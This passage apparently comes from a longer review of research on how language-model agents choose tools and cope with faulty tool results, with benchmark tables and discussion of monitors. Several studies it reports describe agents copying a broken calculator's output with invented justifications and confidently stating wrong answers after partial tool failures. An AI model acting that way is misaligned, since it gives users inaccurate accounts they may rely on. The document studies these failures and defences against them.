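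*TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how models cope with useless tools and missing ones. They started from MATH, a dataset of competition problems with written solutions. A language model turned the steps of each solution into small Python functions, such as one that lists the common divisors of two integers. This produced 12,369 tools for 7,699 problems.

To check the tools, the researchers ran each one on five inputs and had three models vote on whether the outputs matched the tool's description. Seven models, most of them small, then attempted the problems. The researchers generally kept a problem if at least one of these models solved it while using a tool from the problem's own solution.

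They then added 5, 10, 20 or 50 distractors, which are tools from other problems. The least similar distractors came from a different area of mathematics, and the most similar ones shared keywords with the intended tools. In another condition, the researchers removed the intended tools and left only the distractors. With five distractors from the same area of mathematics, the three strongest models got these results:

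| Model | Catalogue | Accuracy | Problems with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | Intended tools | 98.4% | 65.6% |
| Claude 4.6 | Intended tools and distractors | 97.8% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.6 | Only distractors | 97.8% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Intended tools | 99.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Intended tools and distractors | 99.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Only distractors | 98.9% | 17.6% |
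| GPT-5 | Intended tools | 99.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | Intended tools and distractors | 99.2% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | Only distractors | 99.0% | 0.3% |

All three models got nearly everything right, and GPT-5 and Gemini mostly did so without tools. Claude used tools on most problems but largely stopped when only distractors were left, apparently recognising that they were of little use. The high scores aren't surprising, because the researchers had mostly kept problems that small models can solve. The results show that useless tools don't easily mislead these models, but they don't measure how well the models would choose among tools they need.

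### More steps and missing tools

Choi and colleagues also counted how many steps each problem takes, treating steps that don't depend on each other as one. They report accuracy by number of steps for three smaller models:

| Model | Catalogue | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No tools | 88% | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | Intended tools | 88% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | Five unrelated tools | 74% | 66% | 46% |
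| Qwen2.5-7B | No tools | 76% | 40% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Intended tools | 84% | 78% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Five unrelated tools | 89% | 71% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | No tools | 57% | 22% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Intended tools | 61% | 39% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | Five unrelated tools | 20% | 9% | 3% |

Accuracy falls as problems take more steps, even when the catalogue contains only the right tools. These tools helped GPT-4o mini only on the longer problems. Llama did much worse with unrelated tools than with no tools, and so did GPT-4o mini on problems with two or four steps.

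Qwen did far better with unrelated tools than with none, so most of its apparent gain from the intended tools must have another cause. That cause is probably the prompt, which told models with tools to plan first and then reason one step at a time. Qwen could also improvise. In one problem, it had to calculate 2a + 3b for two complex numbers but had no tool for them, so it treated them as two-dimensional vectors, added those and got the right answer.

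Adding distractors to the intended tools did less harm. At six steps, GPT-4o mini averaged about 62% with the least similar distractors and 60% with the most similar. Choi and colleagues conclude that similar distractors do more damage on long problems, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for problems with eight or more steps are all multiples of one seventh, so this group probably contains only seven problems.

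### Errors that occur together

The researchers also classified the errors in the three smaller models' failed attempts into nine types, such as a bad plan, a wrong tool or a wrong argument value. For each pair of types, they calculated how often one occurred in attempts that contained the other. For example, if 40 failed attempts contain a wrong argument value and 30 of those also contain a wrong tool, the figure is 75%.

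When Llama had only the intended tools, its selection errors were mostly separate from its other errors. When there were also distractors, selection errors occurred alongside more types of error, and when the intended tools were missing, they occurred alongside nearly all types. One error can lead to another. In the coats example, `add_percent` returns 109.20, so the next call, `multiply(109.20, 3)`, has a wrong argument even though the model copied the number correctly.

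But when the catalogue contains only distractors, almost any call counts as a selection error. If 90% of failed attempts contain a selection error, then about 90% of the attempts with any other type of error will contain one too, even if the errors are unrelated. Choi and colleagues say that these figures don't establish causes.

They also compared three controllers, the programs that organise a model's calls. One was the ReAct loop, and another had the model write a short plan before starting that loop. The third, DFSDT, lets the model abandon an attempt, go back and try a different call. The test used 329 harder problems, for which people had written 362 tools, and the catalogue contained only the intended ones:

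| Model | Steps | No tools | ReAct | DFSDT | Plan, then ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 42% | 29% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 9% | 45% | 45% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 29% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 18% | 68% | 59% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 12% | 42% | 31% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 | 5% | 41% | 55% | 55% |

Planning helped Qwen at every problem length. The evidence for the other two models is weaker. There appear to be only about 22 seven-step problems, so GPT-4o mini's 14-point lead over ReAct on them would amount to about three problems. On problems with eight or more steps, Llama did worse with a plan (23%) than without one (46%).

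### Searching 47,000 tools

A model's context can easily hold descriptions of fifty tools but not tens of thousands, so a search program usually compares the request with the tool descriptions and gives the model a short list. ToolBench, a test built on real web services, has 46,985 tools. On its hardest tasks, which require several tools from different categories, a keyword search ranked a suitable tool first for only 10% of requests, and a search by similarity of meaning did so for 18%.

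In *ToolWeaver*, Fang, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead trained Llama 3 8B to name the tool directly. An earlier method, ToolGen, gives every tool its own token, which adds almost 47,000 tokens to the model's vocabulary. ToolWeaver identifies each tool by two codes with 1,024 possible values each, which allows more than a million combinations but adds only 2,048 tokens. Tools that are often used together, such as ones for weather and air quality, can share the first code, so the model can learn that they are related.

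On the hardest tasks, ToolWeaver ranked a suitable tool first for 88% of requests, compared with 81% for ToolGen. It completed 52% of the 61 tasks, compared with 36% for ToolGen, a difference of about ten tasks. On the easier tasks, the two methods were usually close. Training with ToolWeaver also damaged the model's other abilities. The model's average score on six general tests fell from 66.8% to 58.4%, although with ToolGen it fell to 43.9%.

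Fang and colleagues then classified the first error in each failed run. The first error was choosing the wrong tool in 71% of failures on single-tool tasks and in 95% on the hardest tasks. Part of this increase is expected, because harder tasks require more choices.

These percentages probably overstate the role of selection. Once a run contains a wrong tool, the analysis ignores any later mistakes in the arguments. The analysis also counts a tool as wrong if it differs from the one in the reference solution, even though another tool might have worked. For example, the catalogue includes several calculators for body mass index, and more than one of them might have been suitable.

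### Names that a model expects

A model may also call a tool that doesn't exist. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute many such errors to the names in the catalogue. A small model may ignore an unfamiliar name and write one that sounds more natural. Their method, PA-Tool, has the model suggest 32 names for each tool based on its description, then picks the one with the most close variants among the others, which is probably a name familiar to the model. For example, it renamed `Figlet` to `ascii_converter`. In a blind comparison, people preferred the new names far more often than the old ones.

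With the new names, Llama 3.1 8B invented 80% fewer tools, confused similar tools 24% less often, and chose unrelated ones 19% less often. On a test of 105 requests, it picked the right tool for 68.6%, up from 58.1%. But in a simulated shop where the model had to complete whole customer requests, its success rate rose only from 9.7% to 11.1%.

This model's accuracy depended partly on the tools' names. It fell from 58.1% to 31.9% on the 105 requests when the researchers reversed the names or replaced them with random characters, even though the descriptions stayed the same. Accuracy was 48.6% when they swapped real names between tools, so that most of the names were wrong but still plausible.

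A simpler remedy is to restrict the model to generating tool names that exist. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the same test from 49.5% to 78.1%, compared with 55.2% for renaming. But it can make a model choose a tool when none fits. On requests with no suitable tool, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 60.9%.

ToolWeaver already has this restriction, so when it picks the wrong tool, that tool is always a real one. Renaming tools reduced confusion between real tools much less than it reduced invented names, so renaming would probably fix only a modest share of ToolWeaver's errors.

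Larger models generally gain less from renaming because they invent fewer names. On the 105 requests, GPT-4.1 mini improved from 79.1% to 82.9%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell slightly, from 75.2% to 74.3%. The gain can still be large on tasks that require several tools, where GPT-4.1 mini improved from 72.2% to 84.3%.

The results for small models therefore apply only in part to current frontier models, which are probably much less likely to invent tool names or do worse when unrelated tools are present. It is unclear whether frontier models would also choose well from 47,000 tools, because ToolWeaver's error analysis covers only a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, and the *TOOLMATH* problems were too easy to require tools. The results apply more directly to developers who use small models to save money.

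### Learning from which tools helped

A description may not reveal how well a tool works. *Learning to Select Visual Tools from Experience* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, CVPR 2026) uses trial and error to train a model to choose among 23 visual tools. These include programs that convert charts to tables and others that describe geometric diagrams in formal language, often in several versions of different quality. The selecting model is given only each tool's number and type. A second model, which stays unchanged during training, uses the chosen tools' outputs to answer the question.

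The selector earns 1 point if the answer is right with the tools. It loses half a point if the tools turn a right answer into a wrong one, and gets nothing if the answer is wrong both with and without them. The researchers trained it on 2,400 examples. In one version, it can choose again up to twice if the answering model reports low confidence. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B in both roles, except where GPT-4o made the selection, the results were:

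| Selection | Charts | Altered charts | Geometry3K | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 76.4% | 62.3% | 54.0% | 46.7% |
| Untrained Qwen | 76.1% | 66.8% | 51.3% | 48.5% |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 73.0% | 66.4% | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Trained, one round | 79.1% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 50.8% |
| Trained, up to three rounds | 79.9% | 75.8% | 57.0% | 52.1% |

Untrained selectors sometimes did worse than using no tools, even when the stronger GPT-4o chose the tools. The trained selector improved all four results. Without retraining, it also raised GPT-4o's accuracy in answering questions about ordinary charts from 84.3% to 88.1%.

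However, most of the gain on ordinary charts came from learning which tools work well in general. Using the single best tool on every question gave 78.3% accuracy, only 0.8 points less than the trained selector in one round. Picking the best tool for each question would have given 88.0%, though this figure includes some answers that were correct by chance.

### Calls that don't help

The selector's reward also fails to discourage unnecessary calls, because a right answer earns the same point whether or not it needed a tool. *ToolGate* (2026) shows how common these calls can be. In its experiments, vision-language agents gave a provisional answer before and after each tool call. Of all calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9% did the opposite, a net gain of 19 right answers per 1,000 calls. The other 78% didn't change whether the answer was right, though some may have provided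 information for a later step.

ToolGate decides before each tool call whether to run it. This reduced the average number of calls per task from 2.73 to 1.02, mostly by blocking calls that would have made no immediate difference.

Telling a model to make fewer calls is a cruder approach. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18 simulated environments where only some tasks required a tool. Prompts that discouraged tool use also suppressed calls the models needed. Having the model first reason about whether it needed a tool lowered accuracy on hard tasks. The paper's own method, Probe&Prefill, cut calls by 38% while lowering accuracy by 1.7%. The best alternative with similar accuracy cut calls by only 4.2%.

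If an agent makes one call per question and the 1.7% means percentage points, 1,000 questions would take 380 fewer calls and produce 17 fewer correct answers. That trade would be worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth less than about 22 calls. On a separate search test, Probe&Prefill avoided up to 56% of calls without losing accuracy.

Calling a tool every time isn't necessarily better than never calling one, as the earlier example of GPT-5.5 and web search showed. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to call a tool in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, its calls cost less than $6 for a whole set of questions. At that price, the main benefit of better decisions would be accuracy, but calls to expensive services can make up most of an agent's costs.

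### Preferring tools that people can check

Several tools may be able to answer the same question, but some results may be easier for a user to check. *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools* (2025) describes a framework in which a model compares several ways to solve a problem. Each tool is scored on how reliable it is and how easily a person can find a mistake in its work, and the model should choose the solution with the best score.

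The LIT paper uses a calculator as an example of a tool that is reliable everywhere. A linear model, which predicts a value from a weighted sum, becomes unreliable when new data differ from the data used to build it, but a person can read the weights to see why a prediction is wrong. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, is also unreliable on such data, and its errors are hard for a person to explain.

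On 1,300 questions about patents and research papers, with eight tools available, the framework led a range of models to choose more reliable tools without a substantial loss in performance. The models used more tokens because they had to compare several solutions. The framework therefore mainly makes answers easier for a user to check, and this depends on the developer setting the costs sensibly. It will also steer the model towards a tool that has a good score but contains a bug.

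## Tools that return wrong results without an error message

When a calculator crashes, the agent receives an error message and can try again or use another tool. This is a visible failure, as is a timeout or a rejected argument. If a faulty calculator instead returns 293,784,331 for the boxes of labels when the answer is 293,784,931, the error is silent, because the wrong number looks plausible and no message comes with it. Most of the silent errors described so far began with the model, which picked the wrong tool or gave a working tool the wrong input. But a tool can also return a wrong result when the model picks the right tool and gives it the right input.

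*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) mentions an incident in which an agent requested content and received a stored copy of an error page instead. The agent treated the error page as the content and wrote a confident analysis of it. In that system, people reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the silent failures.

### The broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models notice when a calculator is wrong. The researchers generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and gave each one to five models along with a calculator's result. To simulate a broken calculator, they changed one digit of the result (25 became 21), added or removed digits (25 became 205), or flipped the sign (25 became −25).

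| Model | Best result without calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

All five models did worse with the broken calculator than without one. They tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it, even on problems they could have solved themselves.

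A short warning that the tool can be wrong, with a request to check its output, helped the weaker models a lot. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 gained only two or three points, because they already got most of the problems right. Adding a confidence score to the warning made little difference to most models, even though the researchers calculated the scores from the true answers, which a real tool couldn't do.

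The models recognised wrong results more easily than they replaced them. In another test, they only had to accept or reject results, half of which were correct. Without a warning, GPT-4 judged 92% of them correctly, and GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly. With a warning, the smaller models also rejected many correct results. All the models rejected far fewer wrong results when the true answer was above a million, where a calculator is most useful.

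### Faulty tools and newer agents

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models, which were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, on 24 tasks such as booking travel or managing files. Each run contained one of four kinds of fault. Three kinds produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument. The fourth silently changed the result, for example by moving a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list.

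The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs where the tool gave an error message and 58.8% of runs where it returned a wrong result without one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without a fault. If they raise false alarms at the same rate in every condition, they noticed about 88% of the faults with an error message and 44% of those without. A line in the prompt telling the agent to check each result made no difference.

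Two fault-free runs agreed with each other only 63.3% of the time, and agents left the files or bookings in the expected state about as often after a silent error. The error could still do harm. It changed only what the agent read, so an agent could make the right booking and tell the user the wrong price.

Silent errors did far more damage in ToolMaze, a test by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*. Its tasks require a chain of several tools, one of which fails. The failure is either an error message or a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so the agent can fix it by trying again, while a lasting fault requires another tool or, if there is none, an honest report of failure. The table shows the share of tasks that three of the models completed, with and without a warning about tool failures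 in the prompt:

| Model | Warning | No fault | Temporary error message | Lasting error message | Temporary silent error | Lasting silent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 77.00% | 49.00% | 27.00% | 5.75% | 6.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 76.25% | 75.50% | 39.50% | 27.75% | 25.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 71.25% | 59.75% | 30.00% | 6.75% | 9.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 68.75% | 65.25% | 42.50% | 43.25% | 34.00% |
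| MiniMax-M2.7 | no | 56.50% | 36.50% | 22.75% | 9.50% | 7.25% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | yes | 55.50% | 44.25% | 25.25% | 9.25% | 9.00% |

The warning helped Claude and Gemini considerably, unlike the extra line in Kraishan's prompt. This may be because a negative stock count is impossible, so a model that looks for mistakes can find it, while a price that is 30% too high may look normal. The models also differ, and MiniMax gained almost nothing from the warning on silent errors.

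Partial results seem especially dangerous. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) inserted nine types of fault into 2,100 runs with real files, databases and a local web server. Between 19% and 68% of runs recovered correctly, and 6–26% ended in a wrong answer that the agent stated as fact. When faults returned only part of the data, up to 38% of runs ended in such an answer. Agents were more likely to admit failure when a tool refused access.

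It isn't clear whether more reasoning helps agents handle wrong tool results. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing the agents' written reasoning raised the rate of confident wrong answers by 8.3 percentage points. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models detected faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next step more often, by 10.4 points, and recovered about as well as the ordinary ones.

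### Error messages and task success

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that arose naturally. Its benchmark has 108 tasks, such as grading homework that arrives by email, across 32 applications. The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of them. When a call failed, the agent received the error message and could continue.

All the models made some calls that failed, but the frequency of failed calls did not correlate significantly with a model's overall success rate. Li and colleagues suggest that error messages may help a model learn how a tool works. For most models, however, runs with failed calls succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5.

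This difference doesn't show that the errors caused the failures, because longer tasks have more opportunities for both. If each call has a 5% chance of failing, a task with five calls has a 23% chance of at least one error, and a task with 30 calls has a 79% chance. Even if the errors were harmless, runs with errors would tend to be longer, and longer runs generally fail more often.

ToolMaze avoids this problem because the researchers decide where a fault occurs. Visible failures can do harm, as a temporary error message lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 77% without a fault to 49%. With the warning in the prompt, the rate stayed at 75.5%. A silent error still lowered the model's success rate by nearly 50 percentage points despite the warning.

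### Crops that miss their target

An image tool can do exactly what the model asked and still return the wrong result. *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the training of an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. The model was given a picture of a laptop and asked what kind of mark was on the black part of the screen. The model estimated the coordinates of some text on the screen and cropped the picture there. The code ran without an error but returned part of the keyboard. Two more attempts returned more of the keyboard and part of the table.

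The model then wrote that its crops had targeted the keyboard instead of the screen. It called a detector with the phrase "text on the screen", and the detector found the right region. The new crop contained the text "bot?", and the model correctly answered "question mark".

The model could notice the mistake because the returned picture showed the wrong object, whereas a wrong number from a calculator contains no such clue. But noticing the mistake wasn't enough to fix it. After the first crop, the model recognised that it had missed the screen, yet it guessed coordinates twice more before changing its method.

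Mao and colleagues attribute such failures partly to how small models learn to use tools. Small models often imitate a larger model's tool calls, but they can't estimate coordinates as accurately because they are worse at detecting fine visual details. ToolVision therefore tests whether each step in a training example would help models of different sizes. A large model proposes tool calls, and after each one, eight models try to answer the question from the evidence collected so far. The method drops the attempt if their average score falls or if two calls in a row bring no improvement.

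In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model earned a bonus for using tools successfully, but only on questions where they helped. To find these questions, Mao and colleagues had the model answer every question 16 times without tools. If at most eight answers were right, the model got eight more attempts with tools available. The bonus was 0.5 points if at least two of these attempts succeeded with a tool and at most one succeeded without one, and 0.2 points if exactly one attempt with a tool succeeded.

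The table shows results on two tests with high-resolution pictures (V\* and HRBench 8K), a test with scientific figures (ArxivQA) and a counting test. The counting error is the average difference between the model's count and the true number of objects.

| Version | V\* | HRBench 8K | ArxivQA | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.5% | 68.1% | 58.3% | 44.7 |
| Imitating the larger model | 59.7% | 60.8% | 59.5% | 16.1 |
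| Filtered examples | 77.0% | 69.5% | 66.9% | 15.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, same bonus for every question | 77.0% | 68.6% | 69.1% | 12.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, bonus only where tools help | 85.9% | 75.9% | 74.5% | 11.6 |

Plain imitation made the model worse on both high-resolution tests. The model trained this way cropped more pictures than the one trained on filtered examples, but it never used the detector to choose the region. Without a bonus, the model eventually stopped calling tools because each call added a chance of failure.

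The selective bonus probably mattered more than the filtering. When the imitating model was trained with the same reinforcement learning, it reached 83.8% on V\*, only 2.1 points below the full method. Mao and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The bonus depends only on a correct final answer and on calls that run without errors, so the laptop example would receive the full bonus despite the three misplaced crops.

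### Correct outputs that don't help

A tool can also return a correct result that the model can't use. For instance, a detector may return the exact outline of a cabinet as a long, compressed string of numbers. The model can't tell from the string which object is outlined.

*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws such outlines onto the picture so that the model can inspect them, and also stores the original data under a name. If the next step is to measure how far away each cabinet is, a Python program combines the stored outlines with a stored depth map, so the model doesn't have to copy the numbers and risk getting them wrong.

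The system raised the average score on 22 benchmarks by 9.7 to 12.6 points for eight models. GPT-6 Astra improved from 60.3 to 70.2, and GPT-6 Luna from 45.8 to 56.5. GPT-6 Luna scored 45.6 and 43.8 with two other systems that gave it tools, Visual Sketchpad and Codex, which is no better than it scored unaided, so access to tools alone was not enough. The systems may also offer different tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from presenting the outputs better. On one set of visual questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 44.7 to 37.1.

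A model can also ignore a usable result, as the models described earlier did when they recalculated what Python had already computed. Or it may never request the result it needs. *OWLViz* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 248 questions about photos. Some of the photos were dark or blurred, and some of the questions required a web search. People got 69.2% right, while the best model without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 27.1%. Tool-calling agents did even worse, often because they failed to use the available tools effectively.

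The user gets a wrong answer in all of these cases, but the fixes differ. A misplaced crop requires a better way to locate the object, and an unreadable outline requires a different output format. If the model never called the tool, improving the tool won't help. Developers can usually tell which problem occurred from a log of the tool calls and their outputs.

### Ways to catch a wrong result

The simplest defence is to check whether a result is plausible. For the boxes of labels, the answer should be near 50,000 × 6,000, or 300 million. This check would catch a missing digit, but not the wrong digit in 293,784,331.

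Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor derives such checks from normal runs. It records, for example, which values are always positive, which dates always come in the same order, and which pairs of numbers always have the same linear relationship. If a later result breaks one of these rules, the monitor adds a warning and a list of other tools the agent could use, but the agent can ignore both.

On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent errors, a warning with a list of tools raised the completion rate across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate experiment, a warning without the list had no measurable effect. Knowing that a result is suspicious apparently doesn't help an agent much unless it knows what to try next.

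The monitor can detect only violations of the rules it has learned. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested it on faults based on real incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen the types of rule, and it caught about 46%. It flagged 25 of 30 violations visible in structured values, but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. The warnings didn't raise the completion rate, partly because about two thirds of the runs succeeded despite the fault. Some of these successes were misleading. Where the corrupted value could be traced, the agent passed it on in roughly one run in five, and about two thirds of those runs still counted as successful.

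Another kind of monitor checks the agent's claims against the tool outputs. Kaynar and colleagues built one that also gives the agent feedback on what to correct. It raised the share of correct recoveries from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered the share of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. But it can't help if a wrong output looks normal.

A second, independent method can catch mistakes that a rough estimate misses. An old method for whole numbers compares remainders after division by 9. These are easy to calculate because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. In 48,217 × 6,093 − 1,250, the three numbers leave remainders of 4, 0 and 8, so the answer should leave the same remainder as 4 × 0 − 8 = −8, which is 1. The result 293,784,931 passes this check because its digits add up to 46, which leaves 1. A result of 293,784,331 must be wrong, since its digits add up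 to 40, which leaves 4.

The method misses some errors, such as two swapped digits. It also can't detect a mistake that both calculations share. If the model mistakenly writes + 1,250 in both, the wrong answer, 293,787,431, has the expected remainder of 8. For images, a second method can be another search for the same objects. In one OpenVLHarness example, a program combined the outlines from two searches and corrected a count that was too low.

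Developers can also test a tool on problems with known answers before an agent uses it, as Luo and colleagues did with ten standard structures. This works well for bugs that affect many inputs. If a tool is wrong on half of all inputs, at least one of ten random tests will almost certainly fail. If it is wrong on 5%, all ten tests will pass about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Rare bugs usually require far more tests, or tests aimed at unusual inputs.

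Certificates, like the ones for solver verdicts, cover each result individually, but the program that checks them can have bugs too. Older versions of the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, could accept a proof of a contradiction. Coq lets users define a data type by listing its cases. For example, a type for the days of the week has seven. If a type had more than 256 cases, Coq's fast evaluator could treat two different cases as equal. A contradiction implies every statement, so a user could exploit the bug to prove anything. Tests with ordinary data types would not have revealed the bug, because very few types have that many cases.
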